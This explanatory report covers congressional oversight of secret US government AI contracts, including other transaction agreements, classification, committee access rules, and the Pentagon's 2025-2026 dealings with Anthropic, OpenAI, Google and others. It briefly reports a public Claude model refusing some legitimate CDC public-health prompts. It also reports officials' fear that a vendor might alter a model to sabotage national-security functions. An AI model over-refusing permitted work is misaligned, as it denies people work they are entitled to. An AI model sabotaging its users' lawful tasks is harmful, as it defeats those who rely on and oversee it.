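# Legislative oversight of secret government contracts for advanced AI systems

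## How a government contract becomes secret, and who may see it

Legislative oversight is how a parliament or congress checks that the executive carries out the law and spends public money properly. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of the US Congress and their staff, defines it as the "review, monitoring, and supervision of federal agencies, programs, activities, and policy implementation". This covers government purchases, including secret ones. When a purchase is secret, however, the legislature has to check a contract that the public cannot see and most legislators will never read.

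Governments have bought weapons and satellites under secret contracts for decades. Military and intelligence agencies now also buy frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a small number of companies make. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.) Most of the terms are secret, but not necessarily classified. The public can lack access to a contract for several unrelated reasons, and even an agreement with nothing classified in it may be very hard to find, partly because of its legal form.

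### Ordinary contracts and other transactions

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. An agency decides what it needs, invites and compares offers, signs a contract with the winner and monitors the work. It usually agrees to a fixed price if it can describe the need precisely, and otherwise may agree to reimburse the contractor's costs. These contracts include standard clauses, some of which let the government see what the contractor is spending.

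An other transaction agreement (OTA) is not subject to that rulebook. The Pentagon's rule in the Federal Register, *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), defines it mainly as a legal instrument other than a procurement contract, grant, or cooperative agreement. It still binds both sides. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that it is called an agreement only to distinguish it from a traditional procurement contract. The Pentagon has used OTAs since 1989, when its advanced research agency, DARPA, received the authority to sign them, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), which argues for wider use. Officials and the company negotiate most of the terms, and GAO notes that the usual clauses on costs appear only if the officials decide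 to include them.

OTAs are now a large part of military buying. GAO found that in fiscal year 2024 the Pentagon obligated more than $16 billion through prototype OTAs and $2 billion through production OTAs. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* includes pilots and novel applications of commercial technology for defence purposes in its definition of a prototype, so a company's existing AI model, tried out on a military task, can qualify. If the prototype succeeds and the department chose the company through competition, the department may award it a production deal without further competition.

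The same statute determines when Congress must be notified in advance. In the version in force when the Pentagon signed the AI agreements in July 2025, a prototype project that the department expects to cost between $100 million and $500 million, including options, needs only a written finding by a senior contracting official or agency director. Above $500 million, the department must notify the defence committees in writing at least 30 days beforehand. The threshold applies to each agreement separately, so four $200 million prototype agreements require no advance notice even though they total $800 million. A follow-on production deal above $100 million requires notice, but only when it is awarded.

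Those dollar figures are ceilings, the most the government may spend under an agreement. The obligation is the money it has actually committed so far, which can be far less. The journalist Jack Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that in March 2026 the obligation on OpenAI's $200 million agreement stood at $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling. A separate $3.5 million contract for AI training at US Cyber Command, which hardly anyone had noticed, was the bigger payment. Headlines about $200 million deals therefore overstate what a company has received, though they are a fair guide to how much the Pentagon may spend before it needs a new agreement.

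### Four ways to keep a contract from view

Classification is the most familiar way a government contract becomes secret. Executive Order 13526 lets the president and designated officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it concerns a listed subject, such as military plans, intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of security systems, and they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security. Information is confidential if they expect damage, secret if they expect serious damage, and top secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". Officials may not classify something to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. To see classified information, someone in the executive branch needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which is an official's finding that the person requires the information for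 a lawful government task. Because the rules apply to information rather than whole contracts, the Pentagon can announce a contract and its maximum value while keeping the description of the work secret. A purchase counts as a classified contract if its terms, the work or its existence is classified.

Some programmes restrict access further. A special access programme (SAP) is a classified programme with stricter access limits than its classification level alone would require, and a controlled access programme (CAP) is the intelligence agencies' equivalent. A top secret clearance alone is not enough for access to either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), senators may not store special access material in their personal offices, and the House allows it only in a room with a special security certification.

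Contract information can also be kept confidential for commercial reasons, separate from national security. A company that sells an AI model may regard its prices, its technical documents and the limits it places on customers as trade secrets, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such material without legal authority. Agencies and companies have sometimes cited the act when refusing to give Congress information. The argument is weak because federal courts have held that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding documents from Congress. The courts reasoned that giving documents to a committee does not publish them. The Congressional Research Service also finds no sign in the act's legislative history that its drafters meant it to apply to Congress. A company that wants legal protection can ask for a "friendly subpoena", a formal demand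 that it is willing to obey.

The last kind is non-publication. Agencies must list their awards on USAspending.gov, the public website for federal spending. BillSponsor's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* (2025), a summary of a bill to change the reporting rules, explains that the legal definition of a "federal award" does not include OTAs, so these deals can stay off the site without anyone marking them secret. A bill sponsor's statement on Capitol Releases says, attributing the figure to GAO, that $77.5 billion in Pentagon spending between fiscal years 2021 and 2025 never reached the site, some of it through OTAs.

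Congress has begun to deal with this. Senator James Lankford's office announced in *Senate Unanimously Passes Lankford, Ernst-led Bipartisan Bill to Stop Secret Spending* that the Senate had approved a bill that would put OTAs on the site. The Congressional Record's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* shows the House taking up its own version in 2026. Lankford's office accuses bureaucrats of "circumventing the law" by leaving OTAs out, which seems unfair, since the bill exists because current law does not require OTAs to be reported.

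Researchers could also find OTAs on FPDS.gov, a procurement database. In late February 2026, Poulson reports, the government began redirecting its visitors to SAM.gov, where they need an account to see the same records. The login requirement deters casual readers and identifies the rest. Non-publication also affects Congress. Poulson's *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars* quotes a 2023 GAO warning that policymakers and the public would lack complete figures until Congress added OTAs to the reporting list.

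### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. The description of work in an AI contract could show a foreign government which tasks an agency gives a model, which networks the model runs on and where analysts are short of help. An adversary who knows which model an agency uses can study it for weaknesses. In intelligence work, disclosure can endanger human sources and expose collection methods that stop working once the target learns of them. Withholding papers to protect the public is also an old principle. In the 1790s, the House investigated a lost battle in its first inquiry into the executive. President Washington concluded that he should hand over the papers the public good permitted and refuse those whose disclosure would injure the public. He then gave the House what it had asked for.

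Secrecy can help overseers. Grossman and Simon (2008) observe in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* that intelligence officials are wary of sharing information with members of Congress who may be looking for a "gotcha" moment, and that a private rebuke in a closed hearing can deter misconduct.

Defenders of OTAs usually cite speed. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the agency is no longer buying anything innovative. AI models go out of date much faster than that. OTAs also attract companies that have never sold to the government and do not want to build special accounting systems for it or risk their intellectual property. These are strong reasons to have a flexible way of signing deals, but they do little to justify leaving the deals off USAspending.gov, because publishing a company's name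 and an amount after signing would not delay the signing.

### Who in Congress may see what

Members of Congress do not need security clearances. The executive branch's lawyers hold that members, as constitutionally elected officers, are "presumed to be trustworthy". They still have to meet the need-to-know test. A member can argue that the duties of the office satisfy it, but the executive has claimed the final decision. The Congressional Research Service concludes that classification alone is probably not a legal ground for refusing Congress, since neither the executive order nor any other law restricts its access. But the agency holds the documents, so in practice committees bargain for access. They may agree to read the papers in the agency's secure rooms, accept redactions or exclude their staff.

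Unlike members of Congress, aides need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and each chamber limits how many aides may have one. A House member may have two cleared personal aides, and neither may have access to sensitive compartmented information, the category that protects much intelligence. A senator may have two, or three if the senator sits on certain committees, including Armed Services. Committee chairs decide which committee posts require a clearance. These limits matter because a busy member does not read a long technical agreement alone. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that members depend on aides to sift the material and that those aides often lack the clearance to do it.

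In practice, access runs mostly through committees whose members and some of whose staff may see classified information. The armed services committees write defence policy and oversee the Pentagon. Under House Armed Services' fairly open rule, any House member may ask to review its classified holdings, subject to the need to know. The appropriations committees, which write the spending bills, question agency heads every year about programmes and budgets, but Grossman and Simon found that they mostly did not see the secret information on which the intelligence committees relied. By law, the two intelligence committees must receive the fullest reporting on the spy agencies' work, and they guard it most closely. If another House member asks to see the House intelligence committee's files, the chair, after consulting the senior minority member, may allow full access, partial access, only a briefing,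 or nothing, and may decide whether the member can take notes.

In exceptional circumstances, the president may limit notice of a covert operation to the "Gang of Eight", the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber of Congress and on each intelligence committee. By custom, officials may also brief only the four intelligence committee leaders on other sensitive activities. Neither arrangement was designed for purchasing, and an AI contract is not in itself a covert operation.

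People who are allowed to read a classified document may not discuss it freely. Every House member swears, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath, but the Senate's ethics committee can investigate leaks from the Senate Intelligence Committee. Cleared aides who break the rules can lose their clearance and their job. So a member who finds an alarming clause in a classified AI contract can raise it in a closed hearing but cannot describe it at a press conference. This restriction affects the minority party most, because its members cannot issue subpoenas on their own and would normally rely on public pressure instead.

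### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the best-known account of how Congress watches the executive, gives public pressure a central place. It distinguishes two methods. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative to find and deter violations, as in the yearly budget hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do and complain when something is wrong. In 2014, for instance, after news organisations and an inspector general exposed long and sometimes deadly waits for care at veterans' hospitals, Congress investigated and passed a law.

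Fire-alarm oversight takes Congress little effort because other people watch for problems. McCubbins and Schwartz found it more prominent than police-patrol oversight, in which Congress does the watching itself. *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, a later study, cites data from 1990 in which patrols had overtaken alarms, at least in domestic policy.

Secrecy shuts out the people who would otherwise alert Congress to problems. A losing bidder cannot protest against terms it has never seen, and a civil liberties group cannot object to a use nobody has told it about. "Intelligence is a black box", the former Senate Intelligence Committee chair Bob Graham told Grossman and Simon, because the journalists, academics and interest groups who follow the rest of the government are missing. Congress is left to rely on leaks. It took up the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of calls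 and emails in earnest only after *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. An unclassified OTA that never appears on a public website is nearly as hard for outsiders to discover as a classified contract.

That leaves patrols, so War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the intelligence committees as "the last line of defense". But committees patrolling a secret programme depend on the agency for information. Mary Sturtevant, then an aide on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in 1992 that the staff were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community" they were supposed to oversee (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, 2013). Former senator Mike DeWine described the result: "They answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions."

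Secrecy is not the only obstacle to oversight. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that Congress causes many of its own troubles with intelligence, mainly through its limited expertise and weak control over intelligence budgets, and that members have little electoral reason to fix either. If Zegart is right, giving more members access to more files would improve oversight less than one might hope, particularly when the files concern something as technical as an AI model.

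Vendors are an unusual source of warnings about the AI agreements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on contractual assurances that the military would not use its software for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and its dispute with the Pentagon became front-page news in early 2026. Few suppliers will do the same, because a company that hopes to win the next contract has a strong reason to keep quiet about the current one.

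## The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

The public knows more about the Pentagon's AI agreements than about most secret purchases. The Pentagon itself published only a few short announcements. Most of the other information became public because one supplier sued the department after a dispute, and because a news organisation went to court to get the contract documents.

### The four prototype agreements

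The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the first awards, each with a ceiling of $200 million, on 14 July 2025 (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own instead of answering one question at a time. The office expected to use the workflows in warfighting, intelligence and business systems, but it did not name anything the companies had to deliver.

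In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the publication had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Four AI companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything an armed force does. Their commitments also went well beyond selling software.

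All four agreements contain a two-way information-sharing clause. The Pentagon can give the companies benchmark datasets (tasks for measuring a model's performance), briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go next. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics, in both classified and unclassified sessions. Staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through simulated crises.

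The Pentagon has good reason to want AI companies' advice on adopting AI, since few people know as much about frontier models as those who build them. But a company that gives this advice is also advising the Pentagon on how much AI to buy. A legislator who knew only the company's name and the agreement's spending ceiling would have no reason to suspect that the agreement included such advice.

The companies also agreed to "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers of their own forthcoming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have so far contained little evidence and have emphasised risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf thinks independent assessments would serve the public better. The companies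 do have a conflict of interest, but they can examine their unreleased models before anyone else can, so their forecasts are worth having if someone independent checks them.

Later versions of the contracts added deliverables. The government blacked out the descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so outsiders cannot see what was added.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

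Of the four companies, Anthropic had the closest working relationship with the military. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. It also gave the company a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

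Anthropic's usage policy, the terms its customers accept, was looser for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military typed into its models.

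In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's whole workforce access to AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials in a memorandum on the Pentagon's AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

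The Pentagon argues that the law and the elected government should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also worries that no commander could accept having to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, backs the Pentagon in the dispute. In its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of a critical tool creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

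Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company was describing its product, not second-guessing the military. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable to kill without human control. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". According to Poulson, it was particularly concerned about the personal data that government agencies buy from brokers. Agencies may be able to buy such records lawfully, but until recently they did not have enough analysts to read them all. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

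The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about cases that the law doesn't cover or where it is out of date. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's lawyers settle those cases, and if the programme is secret, their reasoning may be too. A limit in the contract adds a second check, but only as long as one private company can keep insisting on it. The Pentagon is right that a company's contract is an odd place to decide questions about surveillance, but its alternative leaves those decisions to the executive branch unless Congress writes clearer law.

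### The break with Anthropic

Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language by email from early December. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the government, which would treat it as essential to national security.

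The Pentagon offered a compromise that week. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the talks, who said the offer included some of Anthropic's wording on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought the offer still let the Pentagon set the restrictions aside whenever the department considered that necessary. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

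The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X and barred any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The first of the two laws that the Pentagon relied on dates from a 2010 debate in Congress about sabotage of military computer systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might subvert a national security system. The secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, then notify the relevant committees of Congress and explain the reasons. Hegseth signed the formal designation and sent the committees their letters on 3 March, four days after he had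 publicly announced the decision. The letters did not describe any less intrusive measures that the Pentagon had considered.

Michael gave the reasoning for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and called the company "hostile", partly because of how it had dealt with the press. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The executive had said this to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

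### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a different court. Both cases are still pending, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions.

In the California case, which concerned the 2010 law, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed. By then the Pentagon had dropped the central claim of Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic could access a model already installed on military systems. A deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully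 inspect. Its only remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and broken the law on designations. The ruling still allowed the Pentagon to buy AI from other companies.

Anthropic challenged its designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According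 to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

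The fear Katsas described is harder to dismiss than the one in Michael's memorandum, because it concerns how Anthropic might build a model rather than tampering with one the military already has. Testing before deployment is the obvious safeguard, and Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why testing would miss hidden biases. Two of the appeals judges also worried at the hearing that models are unpredictable black boxes, which is true of both Claude and the models that replaced it. The courts differ less about the facts than about how much proof to require from a defence secretary in wartime. Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

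On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November while the request was pending, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was still open in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors.

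Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Hegseth had allowed. On 11 September, after the deadline had passed, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was still under way. In early October, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Analysts who had relied on Claude to sort intelligence data inside Maven, a system that the data company Palantir runs for the military, had to switch to other models.

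### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks late on 27 February, hours after the designation of Anthropic. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's.

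OpenAI relies on a different kind of protection from Anthropic's. It would keep control of its safety systems, run its models only on cloud networks, and have staff with security clearances work alongside government personnel. The cloud restriction excludes "edge" computers, which process data near its source or on the device itself. A model is easier to supervise or cut off in a data centre than on an edge computer, though models on a cloud network can still make automated decisions.

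Altman's public wording on weapons was weaker than Anthropic's. He wrote of "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to the Pentagon's existing policy calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could be responsible for a strike without having chosen its target. In an internal memorandum that *The Information* published, Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, wrote this on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms.

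The released papers allow a partial check on these claims. The Intercept obtained an amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February, under which the company embeds engineers in the military to help officials install and use its system. The engineers can work in the individual services and in combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwar. This matches OpenAI's promise of cleared staff. But their job under that clause is to help the military use the system, and they may or may not be in a position to stop misuse.

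The amendment also contains a section entitled "System Oversight". The government redacted all of it, so readers can't tell whether it describes the safeguards OpenAI advertised or something much weaker. The papers on Google and xAI include no such section, but those companies may have oversight terms in their classified agreements, which The Intercept is still waiting for the government to hand over.

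Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both responded that these were drafts the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such provision.

A request like this can have a legitimate purpose. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Military users have even more reason to ask about weapons and attacks. But a model's refusals are also one of the few limits that work inside a secret system its maker cannot monitor. If the Pentagon and OpenAI removed the provision, outsiders cannot know whether anything replaced it. A member of Congress with the complete final contract could quickly check the denial.

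### Google's deal and the agreements of 1 May

Less is known about the other companies' terms. Bloomberg Government reported that by the end of February the Pentagon had also agreed with xAI to run its Grok model on classified systems, but the documents released so far do not show the terms of that deal.

A source told Axios that in April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified settings for "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*). *The Information*, which first reported the deal, said Google would adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. If both accounts are right, the companies accept roughly the same standard for what the military may do but differ over who controls the software that enforces it.

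Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", which is a broad qualification. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage" and that its limits were "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Only the full contract could show whether a court could enforce those limits.

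On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 (IL6 and IL7) of the Pentagon's security scale for cloud computing. IL6 is the standard for processing classified data, and IL7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive information. GenAI.mil, the platform at the centre of the earlier talks with Anthropic, went only up to IL5, which is for sensitive but unclassified material.

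The list includes both model makers such as OpenAI and companies such as Oracle and Amazon Web Services, which mainly provide the computers that models run on. Michael said the Pentagon wanted open-source models, proprietary models and infrastructure from several suppliers because it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Until then, Anthropic had been the only GenAI.mil partner whose models also ran in classified work, through Palantir. Avoiding that dependence is a sound reason to have more suppliers, whatever one thinks of how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

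Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, welcomed the change as "long overdue". Kahn expects users to learn the models' weaknesses faster if they can compare several, but thinks the Pentagon must also train those users to avoid automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to a machine.

After the announcement, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on the classified networks or were still working towards it, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions. The phrase "lawful operational use" also leaves unclear whether any company had negotiated its own limits, as OpenAI says it did in February.

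The military was using AI in war while the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over terms. In March, after Hegseth's ban, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command had used Claude during the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models. Without that information, the company cannot tell Congress whether the Pentagon is keeping to the contract.

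### The intelligence agencies

Much less is public about the spy agencies' purchases. Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, but gives no price or contract terms for either. Judge Lin's order confirms that US intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, but does not name them.

Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, was starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from. Lin took the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. The reports also indicate that an intelligence agency's use of a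 model can differ sharply from its parent department's stated policy.

OpenAI made its one public promise about these agencies on 2 March, when it announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that "Department of War intelligence agencies like the NSA" would not use its services. The promise is narrow. It does not cover US Cyber Command, which is a military command and not an intelligence agency. As Poulson pointed out, OpenAI's training contract with Cyber Command was running at the time. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, once led both Cyber Command and the NSA. The promise also does not cover the CIA, which is not part of the Pentagon.

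## Cleared committees and the reports they receive

Members of the cleared committees can in principle read agreements that the public cannot, but they first have to know that an agreement exists. Congress has therefore passed several laws that require officials to report secret programmes without being asked. Each law covers a different kind of secrecy and requires reports to a different group of members. The laws work well for a secret aircraft or spy satellite but poorly for a commercial AI model on a classified network. The Pentagon could probably have signed the agreements of May 2026 without having to report them to the committees under any of these laws.

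### How the Pentagon reports a special access programme

The Pentagon's main reporting duty comes from section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in December 1987. The reports go to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, including the defence subcommittees of Appropriations, but not to the intelligence committees.

The process begins when the department decides that a programme needs special access protection. Section 119 does not define a special access programme, so the department relies on the executive order on classification and on its own rules, currently the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024). If the department changes its criteria, it must promptly tell the committees and give its reasons.

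The department must then notify the committees of the new programme and wait 30 days before starting it. Section 119 gives the committees no power to block the programme, but they can use the 30 days to ask questions, object in private or threaten its funding.

Once the programme exists, section 119 requires two yearly reports. The one due on 1 February covers new programmes. It justifies their special access status, estimates their total cost and identifies similar programmes or technologies that the department already has. This comparison is useful because two offices unaware of each other's secret work can easily pay for the same thing. The report due on 1 March covers every programme in the budget, with a short description of each, its main milestones, its actual cost in every past year and its expected cost for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that.

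The department must also tell the committees at least 14 days before it changes a programme's classification or makes classified information about it public. In exceptional circumstances it can give shorter notice, with an explanation.

The Pentagon no longer has to send either yearly report, however. In 2015 Congress set an end date for reports that earlier defence bills had required from the department. A year later it kept some of them in force until 31 December 2021, and a note in Title 10 of the U.S. Code lists both special access reports among these. Section 119 still contains both requirements, so a reader who overlooks the note would think the reports were compulsory. The department may still send them, and the committees can ask for the same figures when they consider the budget. The 30-day wait remains in force.

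Section 119 also contains a waiver that lets the defence secretary leave information out of a report if including it would, in the secretary's judgement, harm national security. The secretary may then give that information only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three levels of secrecy. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" programme exists. The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is classified, though the Pentagon still has to report it to Congress. Only eight senior members of Congress may learn of a "waived" programme. The statute lists the two defence appropriations subcommittees separately, and counting their leaders could bring the number to twelve.

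As written, the waiver is narrower than this description suggests. It applies to the yearly reports and to reports on changes in classification, but not to the 30-day notice. Read literally, section 119 entitles every member of these committees to know that a waived programme exists before it starts. But it does not specify what the notice must contain, or whether officials can satisfy it by telling only a committee's leaders. Nor does it specify whether those leaders may bring an aide, which matters a great deal for a technical programme.

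The Pentagon also controls who may talk to Congress about these programmes. An Air Force policy directive requires approval from the Pentagon's special access office for certain special access material, including material for discussions with Congress, and anyone who breaks the policy can lose access to the programme. Agencies have to control the sharing of their most sensitive secrets, but under this rule the people who know a programme best cannot simply tell a committee that it is in trouble.

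### Other kinds of secret programme

The Pentagon uses alternative compensatory control measures to limit who may know about some secret work without making it a full special access programme. PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures*, a copy of section 119a of Title 10, shows that the committees should receive nearly the same yearly reports and 30-day notice as for special access programmes, with a similar waiver. If waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage to the national security", the defence secretary may start a programme at once and notify the committees within 10 days.

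The 2015 law ended only reports that Congress had required by April 2015. Congress passed section 119a in December 2016, so its yearly reports appear to have survived. The Pentagon must therefore report every year on its less protected secret programmes but not on its more protected ones. Congress is unlikely to have intended this.

In 2021 Congress added a separate guarantee to section 119a that neither the defence secretary nor the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the US spy agencies, may limit the defence committees' access to classified programmes within the committees' jurisdiction. The guarantee helps a committee that already knows which programmes it wants to examine.

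Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activities to them. The committees do not have to approve an activity before it begins.

Section 3092 of the U.S. Code places a similar duty on agency heads. They must report significant activities and failures in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of why the matter is significant. If either committee asks for material on an intelligence activity, agency heads must supply it, including the legal basis for the activity. These duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, so they can argue about timing and detail. But under section 3091 they may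 not refuse on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure.

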